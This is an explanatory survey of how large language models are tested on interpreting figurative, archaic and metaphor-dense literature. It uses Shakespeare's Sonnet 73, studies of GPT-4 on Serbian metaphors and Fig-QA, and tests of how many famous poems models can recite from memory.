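# How well large language models interpret figurative, archaic and metaphor-dense literature, and how this is tested

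## What interpreting a literary passage involves and how it is tested

Large language models generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Students, teachers and other readers use them to explain literature. A model can define an old word, interpret a metaphor or write a page of commentary on a sonnet within seconds. Researchers in computing and literary studies have built tests of how good these explanations are, using Serbian, Arabic, Persian, Chinese, German and English literature.

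The tests concentrate on writing that human readers also find difficult. Figurative language uses words to mean something other than their literal sense, as in metaphor, simile, irony and symbol. Archaic language consists of words, senses and grammar that have dropped out of ordinary use or changed meaning. Much of the research bears on whether a text's age and density of metaphor make it harder for a model than contemporary prose. It also raises the question of whether a high score shows that a model has interpreted a passage or only that its answer matched what the markers were looking for.

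### One line of Sonnet 73

In Shakespeare's Sonnet 73, printed in 1609, a speaker who presents himself as old compares himself to the time of year when few or no leaves hang on the boughs. He calls the boughs "Bare ruin'd choirs, where late the sweet birds sang". To explain that line, a reader needs some vocabulary, some history and a sense of how the comparison works, and can easily have one of these without the others.

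Taken literally, the line describes a bare and broken place where birds sang until recently. "Late" means lately, not late in the day, as Shakespeare Navigators' *Notes for Shakespeare's Sonnet 73* point out. Shakespeare Online's *Sonnet 73 Paraphrase* renders the whole line as "Bare ruins of church choirs where lately the sweet birds sang". A paraphrase restates a passage in plain words, and this one is accurate. It modernises "late" and adds the helpful word "church", but it does not help a reader who cannot see why branches should resemble a building.

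Most people now think first of singers when they read "choirs", but the word can also mean the part of a church, east of the nave, where the clergy and choristers sang the service. *Bare, ruined choirs*, a short university gloss from Internet Shakespeare Editions, takes it to mean the place here. *Choir sb*, a historical dictionary entry, lists the line under the same sense, as a transferred use. The word also meant singers in 1600, though, and *Sonnet LXXIII*, an annotated online text of the poem, finds the church sense in only two of Shakespeare's seven uses. Anyone who went by frequency would therefore pick the wrong meaning, but "ruin'd" and "where" indicate that the word refers to a place.

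This is a mild case of semantic shift, a change in a word's meaning that makes a familiar word misleading to a modern reader. It is mild because the church sense survives, at least for cathedrals. Oxford University Press' *Shakespeare's false friends* (2015) gives more misleading examples. "Naughty" meant wicked, so when Gloucester calls Regan a "naughty lady" in *King Lear*, he is condemning her, not scolding her. A "fact" in Shakespeare is always an evil deed. To "wink" usually meant to shut the eyes, and "temper" meant a frame of mind, never anger. When Romeo learns that Juliet is a Capulet and exclaims "O dear account!", he means a harsh reckoning.

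These words are difficult because none of them looks old. In *Remember thy friends*, the linguist David Crystal considers the most dangerous words in Shakespeare to be those that readers wrongly think they know. The critic Helen Gardner (1953) had made much the same complaint in *The Sceptre And The Torch*, where she argued that looking up the hard words does not help when the ordinary ones mislead. Grammar can mislead in the same way. Later in Sonnet 73 a fire lies on the ashes of "his youth", and a modern reader may think the fire is personified, but *Sonnet LXXIII* explains that Elizabethans wrote "his" where we would write "its". Someone who makes such a mistake can still write a fluent explanation that shows no sign of it.

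The line also contains a metaphor, a description of one thing as another. Shakespeare describes the boughs as ruined choirs, which makes the birds choristers. But the boughs already belong to another metaphor, in which the autumn tree represents the speaker's age, so the ruined church stands for the tree, which stands for the man. If a teacher asks what the choirs represent, "the branches" and "the speaker's old age" are both good answers, and a marking scheme that accepts only one will mark some competent readers wrong. Metaphor-dense writing layers figures like this, or packs them close together, over many lines.

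An allusion is an indirect reference to another text, person or event that the writer expects readers to recognise. Many annotators think this line alludes to the English monasteries, which Henry VIII began to dissolve in 1536, 28 years before Shakespeare's birth. Many of their churches fell into ruin. But the line names no monastery, and the commentary *Sonnet LXXIII* gives reasons for doubt. Shakespeare rarely used the word "ruin" for buildings, and English churches also decayed for other reasons. Vandals attacked some in Elizabeth's reign, and the enclosure of common land emptied the villages around others. The monasteries are still the most likely background for a poet writing when he did, but the allusion is an inference that a careful reader could decline to make.

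The best-known explanation of the line comes from the English critic William Empson's *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930). *Tom Paulin's Masterclass The Art of Criticism* reprints the passage. Empson gave a series of reasons why the comparison works. People sing in choirs, as birds do in trees, and they sit there in rows. Choirs contain wood carved into knots. The church around them once resembled a forest, with stained glass and painting for its flowers and leaves, and its remaining walls are as grey as a winter sky. Choirboys have a cold, self-regarding charm that suits the speaker's feelings for the young man he addresses. Empson also cited the destruction of the monasteries and the fear of puritanism. He thought that all these reasons act together, and he located the ambiguity in not knowing "which of them to hold most clearly in mind".

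Empson's paragraph is a piece of close reading, which is interpretation that argues from the details of wording, form and style in a short passage. William Cain, an English professor writing for Slant Books, does the same with an earlier line of the sonnet, where the leaves are yellow, "or none, or few". Cain argues that the word order follows the eye of someone who sees leaves, then notices that they have gone, then finds a few overlooked at first. A paraphrase would not capture this. The critic Helen Vendler, whom Paulin quotes in the London Review of Books, excludes from criticism any remark that would be just as true of the content a paraphrase preserves.

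A reading goes further. It is a disputable argument about how the details of a whole text produce its meaning. Paulin builds one on Empson's mention of the monasteries. He argues that the tree is also a cross and a desecrated church, and that the speaker's hopeless love expresses the anguish of Catholics under a Protestant state, where Shakespeare had to write in code. This explains much of the imagery, but a lament about old age is thin evidence for a claim about Shakespeare's own sympathies.

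Empson's list of the line's meanings is the most famous one, but it is incomplete and, by some accounts, wrong in places. The *Spectator* columnist Dot Wordsworth (2013), in *Dot Wordsworth's week in words*, objects that ruined choirs are not made of wood and that monks, not choirboys, sang in monasteries. Empson can be partly defended on the first point, because the walls were stone but the stalls were wooden, although stalls would not last long in a roofless ruin. Other readers have found meanings that he missed. Merriam-Webster's *Quire* records that "quire" is both an old spelling of "choir" and a word for a set of 24 or 25 sheets of paper, and a post on the blog Language Hat accordingly reads the yellow leaves as the leaves of a book.

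### What a language model is

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the numbers inside it until it becomes good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The result is called a base model. It will tend to continue the first half of a famous sonnet with the second half, and it may respond to an exam question with another exam question. Developers then train it further, on sample answers and on judgements of which answers are better, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The familiar chatbots are all post-trained models of this kind, and *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), a test of close reading at university level, used only post-trained models. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

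A model learns most of what it knows about poems, and about what critics have written on them, in the first stage of training. Later training has more influence on the form of its answers, including their length, their confidence and whether they offer one meaning or several. A weak answer about a poem may therefore result from ignorance of the language or from how later training shaped the model's answers, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score alone.

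### What a test counts as correct

Every test has an answer key that defines which answers count as correct. Choosing the key is trivial for arithmetic, but for a poem such as Shakespeare's Sonnet 73, the choice largely determines what the test can measure.

The simplest answer key is the original wording. A researcher removes a word or a line, or shuffles the lines, and asks the model to restore the poem. A computer can mark the result without a critic's judgement. A good score may reflect a sense of metre, rhyme, style and the order of ideas, but it may also reflect memory, and the test gives no credit for an intelligent alternative. The original wording is also not always certain. The Folger Shakespeare Library's *Textual Notes* show that the 1609 edition has "rn'wd quiers" where modern texts have "ruined choirs", so a model that restored the modern line perfectly would partly be reproducing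 an editor's correction. Most editors accept that correction, but Teramura (2020), in *Shakespeare's Ruined Quires*, considers the foundations of the familiar text "dubious".

Other tests compare the model's answer with a reference explanation taken from an existing gloss or commentary. This works well for catching definite errors, such as taking "naughty" in its modern sense, and for checking whether the model's reading matches what informed readers generally agree on. But a sound point missing from the commentary looks like a mistake. Under a key based on Empson's paragraph, an answer would earn no credit for mentioning the quires of paper. *Sonnet LXXIII* traces the present agreement about the monasteries to Empson's book, so under a key from before 1930, mentioning the monasteries might have earned no credit either.

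An expert can instead write an ideal answer to each question, often with a list of points that a good response must include. This allows much harder questions, such as how the church image changes the autumn image, and the expert can require evidence from the wording. However, the score measures agreement with that expert, and experts differ. For example, Empson's points about the wood and the choirboys would have lost marks if Wordsworth had written the ideal answer.

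Testers can also ask living writers what they meant. The author's intention settles some disputes that commentary cannot, such as whether a poet had a particular event in mind. If the poem is new or unpublished, the model's training data also cannot include discussion of it. But the author's intention cannot settle whether the poem means more than the author intended. Gardner quotes T. S. Eliot's view that a poem's meaning is "what the poem means to different sensitive readers". She accepts the truth in this but insists that a poem is the product of another mind and that readers should try to hear what that mind had to say. Anyone who accepts both points will treat the author's account as important evidence and also consider other readers' interpretations.

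Ratings by judges need no fixed answer. Readers score a response for qualities such as accuracy, insight or use of evidence, and they can reward an interpretation that nobody expected. Of all the keys, this comes closest to how a university teacher marks an essay. The scores depend heavily on who the judges are. A reader who does not know the older sense of "fact" will not notice when a response misses it, and judges can mistake a smooth style for insight, particularly when they have many responses to read. Having several judges mark the same answers independently helps, because researchers can then report how far the judges agreed.

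### Multiple choice, chance and model judges

Many tests use multiple-choice questions rather than free prose. The wrong options, called distractors, are written to look plausible, and they determine how hard a question is. For example, a question might ask what "choirs" means in Sonnet 73 and offer part of a church, a group of singers, some sheets of paper, and a dance. All four meanings have some historical basis. *Choir sb* has a rare example from 1535 in which the word seems to mean a dance. A model that knows only modern English will probably choose the singers, so that distractor is useful. The dance is easy to eliminate. A critic could defend the sheets of paper as a pun, so a model could be marked wrong for a well-informed answer.

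Sui and colleagues turned students' essays into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. They hold that literary works have no objectively correct interpretations, only more and less reasonable ones, so the correct answer is the most reasonable option offered. The course instructor checked that each correct answer left room for three less reasonable ones. A language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, then wrote the less reasonable options for 1,178 of the questions. It was instructed to copy the correct answer's sentence structure but offer a less compelling interpretation. This design suits literature because readers agree more easily on which interpretations are weak than on which are right. But it only tests whether a model can recognise the best of several interpretations, which demands less than thinking of one.

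Multiple-choice scores also need correcting for guessing. Random guessing would earn an average of 25% with four options and 50% with two, which is called the chance level. The corrected score is the raw score minus the chance level, divided by 100% minus the chance level, so 0% matches random guessing and 100% is a perfect score. On a four-option test, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%.

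Correcting for guessing can change how a result looks. *KRISTEVA* includes 42 questions that require ranking contexts, such as historical or literary background, by their importance to a passage. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 33.3% of these right, the same score as random guessing. With only 42 questions and a one-in-three chance on each, a guesser will usually get between 8 and 20 right, or 19% to 48%. On the same questions, o1-preview scored 35.7%, which is one more correct answer than GPT-4o and too small a difference to show that it is better.

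Experts can mark the answers that models write in their own words, but they are slow and expensive. Many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers, usually against a reference explanation or a list of points. A model judge can mark thousands of answers using the same instructions for each. It works best where the marking key is specific, for example where an answer must mention that "late" means "lately". Where the instructions ask for depth or originality, it tends to overrate long and fluent answers. It may also make the same mistakes as the model it is marking, so a judge that misinterprets an old word will pass an answer that misinterprets it in the same way. Researchers can check for these problems by having experts mark a sample of the same answers.

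The most persistent problem is contamination, the presence of a test text, or of commentary on it, in a model's training data. Sonnet 73 is an extreme case. Empson's list of reasons alone appears in full on the web pages of Paulin, Slant Books and *Sonnet LXXIII*. When a model explains that choirs have rows of seats and that Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, it may have worked out the connection from the line or it may be rearranging what critics wrote, and its answer can be the same either way. Knowledge of the poem's text, which some models can recite word for word, will raise scores on tests of filling in missing words. A model that knows the commentary will score higher on tests of explanation, even if it cannot recite a line.

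Contamination also complicates comparisons between old and new texts. The difficult language of a famous old poem can lower a model's score, but centuries of commentary on the poem can raise it. A poem from last year has familiar language and perhaps no commentary, so comparing Shakespeare with a contemporary poet would mix the two effects. To separate them, researchers need old texts that few critics have explained, or metaphors so unlike the usual training data that a model must rely almost entirely on the words themselves.

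## GPT-4 and unfamiliar metaphors from Serbian poetry

*Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) provided the first strong evidence that a language model could explain metaphors that were probably new to it. The study gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a multiple-choice test and asked it to interpret 55 metaphors from Serbian poetry and eight whole English poems. GPT-4 outscored every student in the comparison group on the Serbian metaphors. The 2024 journal version adds details of the marking, some of which make this result less impressive.

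### Choosing between two meanings

The multiple-choice test, Fig-QA, comes from *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid online workers to write pairs of comparisons that start the same way but end with different meanings. For example, a woman's commitment might be as sturdy as oak or as sturdy as plywood, and the model has to choose between "committed" and "uncommitted". The workers had to avoid comparisons that appear often in print or online. After discarding faulty items, the researchers kept 10,256, of which 1,146 form the test set.

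The pairs help detect when a model ignores the comparison and picks whichever answer sounds more likely in general. Such a model gives the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores 50% on individual items. Liu and colleagues found that earlier models relied heavily on this shortcut. GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's previous model, got 65% of individual items right but only 17% of pairs. Ten human volunteers got 94% of the items and 90% of the pairs. The largest GPT-3 also made some very odd mistakes when it had to write the meaning itself. Given a sentence saying that someone had "the swimming ability of a pack of dolphins", it wrote that he had no swimming ability.

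GPT-4 scored 91.3% on single items, against 68.4% for the largest GPT-3. After correction for guessing, GPT-4 scored 83%, GPT-3 37% and the volunteers 89%. On 3.35% of the questions, GPT-4 replied that neither answer was a direct interpretation, and Ichien and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. It therefore picked the wrong meaning about 5.4% of the time, roughly as often as the volunteers did. Some of the improvement over GPT-3 may come from a change of method, because Ichien and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 directly, whereas Liu and colleagues had calculated which answer was more probable under the older models.

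Ichien and colleagues do not report a score for pairs, but the shortcut cannot explain a result this high. Even if each of GPT-4's errors fell in a different pair, it would have got both halves right in about 82% of pairs. The main limitation is that the items are easy. Many are plain similes, such as clothing that has the smell of a crowded gym, and the reader only has to decide whether the clothing smells pleasant or awful.

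### Fifty-five Serbian metaphors

For a harder test, the researchers needed good metaphors that were also unfamiliar. These are hard to find in English because the best metaphors are famous and those that psychologists invent for experiments tend to be weak. The researchers instead used metaphors from Serbian poetry that native speakers rated as apt but did not widely know. Translating them into English made GPT-4 less likely to be relying on memorised text and let it work in its stronger language.

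A literary expert collected metaphors from more than 65 poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and merged similar ones. The researchers rewrote each metaphor in the form "X is Y". Two translators put them into English, and a third checked the result. The researchers also looked for signs that the poems were in GPT-4's training data, but the model could not supply missing lines from them.

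The study compared GPT-4 with 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part for course credit. The researchers gave the students and the model the same request, to interpret an "expression", and did not mention metaphor. Because GPT-4 tended to write more than the students, the researchers asked it for one short sentence. They opened a new chat for each metaphor so that one answer could not influence the next.

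Three undergraduates then marked the answers from 0 to 2. They gave 2 to an answer that aptly applied a property of Y to X, 1 if the property seemed less fitting, and 0 if the answer was blank or made no comparison. The researchers shuffled the answers to each metaphor and did not tell the undergraduates that a machine had written any of them.

Given "Love is radiance", GPT-4 wrote, "Love is the glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives." This is sensible but thin, because it explains one metaphor with another, and a reader puzzled by the original might still be puzzled. GPT-4 did better with "A cemetery is a sad theatre", describing a stage for "the final acts of life" where loved ones gather, which gives the mourners something like the role of an audience. Both answers could earn full marks, because the scale's highest mark is for an apt comparison, whether or not it is illuminating.

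GPT-4's average was higher than that of any of the 39 students. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), mainly because GPT-4 counts as a single participant. Even if GPT-4 were no different from the students, it would have the highest average of the 40 one time in 40.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures differ. It is 0.194 in the preprint and in a conference paper, *Interpretation of Novel Literary Metaphors by Humans and GPT-4* (2024), but 1.94 in the journal article. Under the usual reading of this kind of statistical model, 0.194 means that GPT-4's odds of a higher mark were about 1.2 times a student's, and 1.94 means they were about seven times a student's. The larger figure fits better with GPT-4 having beaten everyone, so 0.194 is probably a misprint.

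Some of the metaphors were less novel than intended. A web search found 19 of the 55 translations word for word on pages from before 2022, including "Love is radiance" in a poem posted in 2016. But the students also scored higher on these 19, and the researchers found no sign that GPT-4's lead depended on them.

### Metaphors turned round

The researchers also reversed the metaphors, so that "Love is radiance" became "Radiance is love". Each student saw some metaphors in the original order and others reversed, while GPT-4 interpreted both versions of all 55.

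Reversing a metaphor should change its meaning. *Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts* (Boisson, Siddique and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that calling an acrobat a hippopotamus means the acrobat is clumsy, while calling a hippopotamus an acrobat means the hippopotamus is graceful. Many other metaphors have no obvious meaning when reversed, such as "A butterfly is a man".

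The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation assume the speaker is cooperating, which includes trying to say something relevant. A listener who hears a peculiar sentence will therefore look for a sensible thing the speaker could have meant. When the sentence is a reversed metaphor, the listener often settles on the meaning of the original metaphor. One student took "A butterfly is a man" to mean that a man goes through "many phases of growth", which is an interpretation of "A man is a butterfly".

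The students restored the original order in 50% of their answers to reversed metaphors, and GPT-4 did so in 56%. GPT-4 still interpreted "Radiance is love" as a description of love, writing that "the emotion of love has the power to illuminate and transform our lives". But it accepted the new order of "A sad theatre is a cemetery" and described a theatre that had lost its purpose and become "desolate and lifeless". GPT-4 and the students tended to restore the same metaphors, with a correlation of 0.79.

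Ichien and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4, like people, is sensitive to what makes communication work. The pattern does show that GPT-4 uses word order, because a model that ignored it would treat the two versions alike, and GPT-4 hardly ever switched the metaphors that were already in their original order. The pattern is weaker evidence that GPT-4 infers what a speaker must have meant. People write about love and men far more often than about radiance or butterflies, so a model could learn from ordinary text which of two nouns a sentence is likely to be about, and would then agree with the students about as often.

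### How good were the students?

The students are the weakest part of the comparison. They were psychology students who had to interpret 55 of these sentences for course credit. About 22% of the marks for their answers were zeros, compared with 2% for GPT-4, which always wrote something. A zero meant that the answer was blank or contained no comparison. Even if the students' other answers had been exactly as good as GPT-4's, GPT-4's average would have been about a quarter higher because it received fewer zeros. Ichien and colleagues put an analysis without the zeros in a supplement, but their main comparison includes them.

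GPT-4 was more reliable than a group of students who had little reason to try hard. Literature students or Serbian scholars would have been a much better comparison group, because this result does not show how GPT-4 would compare with people who read poetry.

The judges were undergraduates too. Asking for a short sentence mostly controlled for length but not for fluency. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of its answers, so a test in which people rate answers favours it. A polished sentence, such as the one saying that waterfalls symbolise "the untamed, powerful energy of nature", might impress a judge although it adds little to the metaphor, "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse".

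The judges also agreed much less about GPT-4's answers than about the students'. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 for the students' answers but only from 0.11 to 0.30 for GPT-4's. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller number of GPT-4 answers, but a likelier reason is that most of those answers received similar marks, which lowers kappa. Either way, the marks are a poor guide to which of GPT-4's interpretations were better.

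The students and GPT-4 also did not see the poems. The expert had taken each metaphor out of its stanza, and the researchers had reduced it to a statement of the form "A is B". Someone explaining "A cemetery is a sad theatre" does not have to decide whether the poet is mourning or mocking the funeral, because the statement does not include that information. The test is best understood as measuring the ability to explain unfamiliar comparisons, which is a necessary but small part of reading a poem.

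### Eight whole poems

The third part of the study used eight whole poems of 10 to 29 lines. GPT-4 could not have seen them in training, because six were unpublished and the other two had appeared only since 2022. Koon Woon and Keith Holyoak, who is one of the study's three authors, wrote three each, and Amanda Gorman and Jay Parini wrote one each. The researchers gave GPT-4 each poem without its title or author and asked for an interpretation.

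Woon, who has also worked as an editor and publisher, acted as the critic. He graded the first seven interpretations "excellent" and the last one "good". He complained that the unknown interpreter was correct about themes and meanings but weak on how a poem makes a reader feel, and compared the interpretations to an attractive meal without much taste. The researchers had not told him that an AI was involved, but by the end he had guessed, suggesting that the interpreter "relies on a formula and perhaps is an AI program".

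Woon made that guess after he had finished grading, so it matters less than the lack of a comparison. He graded no interpretations by people, so we can't know whether a good student would have received the same eight grades. He was not lenient about everything, though. In the preprint, he also assessed two poems that GPT-4 had written, and his comments were scathing.

Holyoak was also grading interpretations of three of his own poems. He knew better than anyone what he had meant in them, but an author may be pleased to find his meaning recognised and not ask for more. According to the preprint, the poets judged GPT-4's interpretations of seven of the eight poems highly accurate. Holyoak was one of these poets, and he knew that the interpretations came from GPT-4.

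The most impressive answer concerned Holyoak's "A Skimming Stone", which compares a life to a stone skipping over water. The researchers asked whether the speaker was more like the child in the poem or the stone. GPT-4 replied that the speaker begins as the child who watches and becomes the stone, and Holyoak confirmed that he had intended this. This is a valid point about how the poem develops, and neither option in the question contained it. But by asking the question, the researchers had already directed GPT-4 to the child and the stone. Eight short poems and one critic are enough to show that a 2023 model could accurately interpret poems it had not seen, but too few to establish how often it would do so.

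### Shared words and surface features

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) argue in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* that when models do well on metaphor tests, it is mostly for reasons unrelated to metaphor. They gave seven open models five sets of sentence pairs, including Fig-QA, and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first. Then they had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, and ran the test again. If metaphor makes these questions hard, the literal versions should be easier.

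The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored between 0.8 and 7.5 percentage points lower on the literal versions of all five sets than on the originals. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to the loss of shared wording. In most of these sets, the second sentence was made by changing a word or two of the first, so the two looked alike until the rewriting removed the resemblance. The wording of the paired sentences diverged most in IMPLI and Figurative-NLI, which also had the largest falls in score.

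Their evidence does not fit neatly with their conclusion that any ability to understand metaphor is explained by surface features, examples in the prompt and linguistic knowledge. Meta4XNLI, the set with the least shared wording, takes its sentences from natural text, and Qwen2.5-72B still got 90.5% of it right, more than on Fig-QA. The literal versions also contained mistakes. For example, Command R+ changed a sentence about a woman who was Chanel's muse to say that she worked as a Chanel model. The tested model reasonably answered that this did not make her a muse, but was marked wrong because the answer key still followed the original sentence.

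The results on Fig-QA suggest something more interesting. These are the scores with the most detailed instructions:

| Model | Metaphorical sentences | Literal versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.2% | 80.6% |

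On Fig-QA, all four small models did better when the metaphors were removed, and all three large ones did worse. We would expect this if only the small models had trouble with the metaphors, and the large ones did worse only because the rewriting was faulty. The pattern is much less clear in the other four sets, but difficulty with metaphor should be most visible in Fig-QA because its writers were told to be original.

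Shared wording cannot explain the Serbian result, because GPT-4 had to write an explanation and had no second sentence to compare. That criticism applies to multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, and it is a good reason to give more weight to tests in which models write their own answers.

### Finding the parts of a metaphor

A fluent explanation can also be vague about which thing corresponds to which. Boisson and colleagues asked models to state these correspondences. They collected 204 short passages, mostly from literature and famous speeches, each containing a comparison of the form "A is to B as C is to D." In the line about bare ruined choirs from Shakespeare's Sonnet 73, the boughs are to the birds as the choirs are to the choristers, whom the poem never mentions. The researchers gave the model one part and asked for the other three, including any the passage left unstated.

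GPT-4 found 77% of the parts that were present in the text and got all of them right for 61% of the comparisons, against 62% and 43% for GPT-3.5. The marking was strict. For "All the world's a stage", GPT-4 lost marks for answering "people" and "actors" where Shakespeare has "men and women" and "players". Boisson and colleagues therefore regard the scores as a minimum, but the passages are well known and were probably in the training data.

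Supplying the unstated part was harder. One passage compares written laws to spiders' webs, which catch only the weak. The unstated part is whatever a web catches, and the judges gave full marks to "small insects" but none to "spiders". GPT-4 averaged 1.21 out of 2, and the best open model, Mixtral 8x22B, averaged 0.75. These averages cover only passages where both models had found the other parts, so they probably overstate how well the models did.

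People found the task difficult too. Five annotators with backgrounds in metaphor studies, linguistics or literature labelled 20 of the passages, and they agreed only weakly on whole comparisons, with an average kappa of about 0.4. Three students without that training gave up. This is another reason to doubt that undergraduates are a useful baseline for literary metaphor, since a model can easily beat them and still miss much that a trained reader would find.

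Boisson and colleagues also excluded passages with nested metaphors because these would have confused the task, a rule that would have ruled out the layered line from Sonnet 73. The Serbian study had also simplified its material, by reducing each metaphor to "X is Y". Neither experiment can therefore show whether GPT-4 can interpret metaphor-dense writing. Only the test on the eight English poems examined this, and it was not systematic.

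### Newer models and matched sentences

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but nobody seems to have repeated the Serbian comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), asked seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to restate metaphors from Fig-QA literally. It then measured how far each restatement lay from the human ones, using software that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. It found that the restatements could drift away from the intended point. A model told that a computer is a turtle, for example, might pick up on a turtle's long life when the writer meant that the computer was slow. But the distances have no fixed scale, so they cannot be converted into a rate of misreadings.

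Ye and colleagues also asked models for substitutes for a metaphorical word, sometimes with its sentence and sometimes without. Some of the suggestions were the same in both cases. Repeating suggestions regardless of context helps with stock metaphors, whose meaning hardly varies, but could mislead a model about a new one. Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, found a compatible result when they asked models to reproduce human ratings of metaphors. They mainly used 300 two-word English metaphors, which people had rated for qualities such as familiarity and aptness. The models could reproduce ratings that depend on which words tend to occur together, but struggled with how the thing described corresponds to the thing it is compared to.

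Language models may be particularly weak at interpreting metaphors that draw on the senses. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) cites an earlier test in which a model interpreted 78% of metaphors correctly but had trouble with those that depend on bodily experience. In surveys described in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, colourblind and colour-seeing adults associated very similar colours with abstract concepts and invented words. GPT's associations were consistent but differed considerably from both groups'. Poets often use colour and touch, so this possible weakness should be tested with real poems.

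To find out whether metaphor itself makes a text harder, researchers would need metaphorical and literal sentences that match in everything else. So far, such sentences come mostly from small experiments with other aims. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) used ten sets of three sentences, such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". The metaphors produced measurably different activity inside the models, but the experiment did not test whether the models understood them correctly. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) tested whether models can tell metaphorical from literal uses, with 30 pairs of sentences in which words hang in the air in one and a banner hangs in the air in the other.

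Larger collections are available, such as *Figurative Archive* (2025), which brings together Italian metaphors from earlier experiments. Many have matched literal counterparts, and some have people's ratings of how familiar and apt they are. Researchers could have people check the wording of both versions of a sentence, then ask a model the same question about each, which would avoid the errors that Command R+ introduced. But the sentences are short and come from psychology experiments, so a test of literary metaphor would require writing literal counterparts for lines of verse.

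## Telling interpretation from recall of famous poems

The Serbian metaphors were a useful test because hardly anyone had explained them in English. Critics have explained Sonnet 73 so often that a model's accurate explanation of it is weak evidence that the model could explain a poem nobody has written about.

Researchers can detect a memorised poem by comparing a model's output with the printed text. A recalled interpretation is much harder to detect, because the same reading of "bare ruined choirs" in Shakespeare's Sonnet 73 can be worded in many ways.

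### Measuring which poems a model can recite

D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, chose 60 poets who published in the United States, from Phillis Wheatley in the eighteenth century to Ocean Vuong in the twenty-first, and took four poems by each. They tried to retrieve every poem from four models in three ways: asking for it by title and poet, asking for it by first line and poet, and entering only the first line. They then counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each answer into the real poem. They classed a poem as memorised if the count was no more than 30% of the poem's length. The allowance is generous partly because editions differ in wording and punctuation.

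When given the first line and the poet's name, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, returned 72 of the 240 poems (30%). Google's PaLM returned ten, and two smaller models, Pythia and GPT-2, returned none. With the first line alone, ChatGPT returned only 26. PaLM continued "I, too, sing America" with an invented poem about amber waves of grain, but gave Langston Hughes's real poem when the request named him.

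The best predictor of whether ChatGPT could reproduce a poem was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of the *Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard teaching anthology. If the regression is linear, as its format suggests, ChatGPT was about 50 percentage points more likely to reproduce a poem by one of those poets, after controlling for the poet's century, race, gender and length of Wikipedia page. ChatGPT could produce Sylvia Plath's "Daddy". Asked for a poem by the contemporary poet Eve Ewing, it invented one, then invented another when told that the first looked wrong. It had no information about James Madison Bell, a prominent nineteenth-century poet. The poems it could recite were largely by poets whom teachers assign, and those poets also attract the most commentary.

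A single request can give the wrong result about whether a model can recall a poem. On one day in July 2023, ChatGPT both refused to supply "Daddy" on copyright grounds and supplied it in full.

Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, ran a looser check on a larger set of more than 4,100 poems, mostly from two American poetry websites. They gave GPT-4 the title, author and first line of each poem and asked for the next five lines. They counted a poem as memorised if any five consecutive words in the response matched the original. They checked 300 poems by hand and found this rule 97% accurate. GPT-4 met the rule for 41% of the poems. This does not show that it had memorised more than ChatGPT, because the poems and the rule for counting them as memorised were both different.

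A search of Dolma, a large open collection of training text, found only 46% of the poems that GPT-4 had memorised. A poem's absence from an open collection therefore does not show that a commercial model was never trained on it.

### Shakespeare, Hafez and the models of 2025

Both studies are now dated. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 350 pairs of consecutive lines from 50 of Shakespeare's sonnets. The model received Shakespeare's name and one line and had to supply the next. For example, a question on Sonnet 73 could give the line about boughs that "shake against the cold" and ask for the line about bare ruined choirs that follows it. *GhazalBench* ran the same test on couplets by Hafez and Saadi, classical poets whom Iranians still quote in conversation. For the Persian verses, it accepted an answer if the errors came to no more than about a fifth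 of the verse's characters.

| Model | Shakespeare | Hafez | Saadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3% | 3.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% | 44.5% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7% | 0.7% | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6% | 0.2% | not tested |

Four of these models can supply most of the sonnets line by line, so a test built on the sonnets contains almost nothing new to them. Models can memorise long prose too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, and a few of them entirely.

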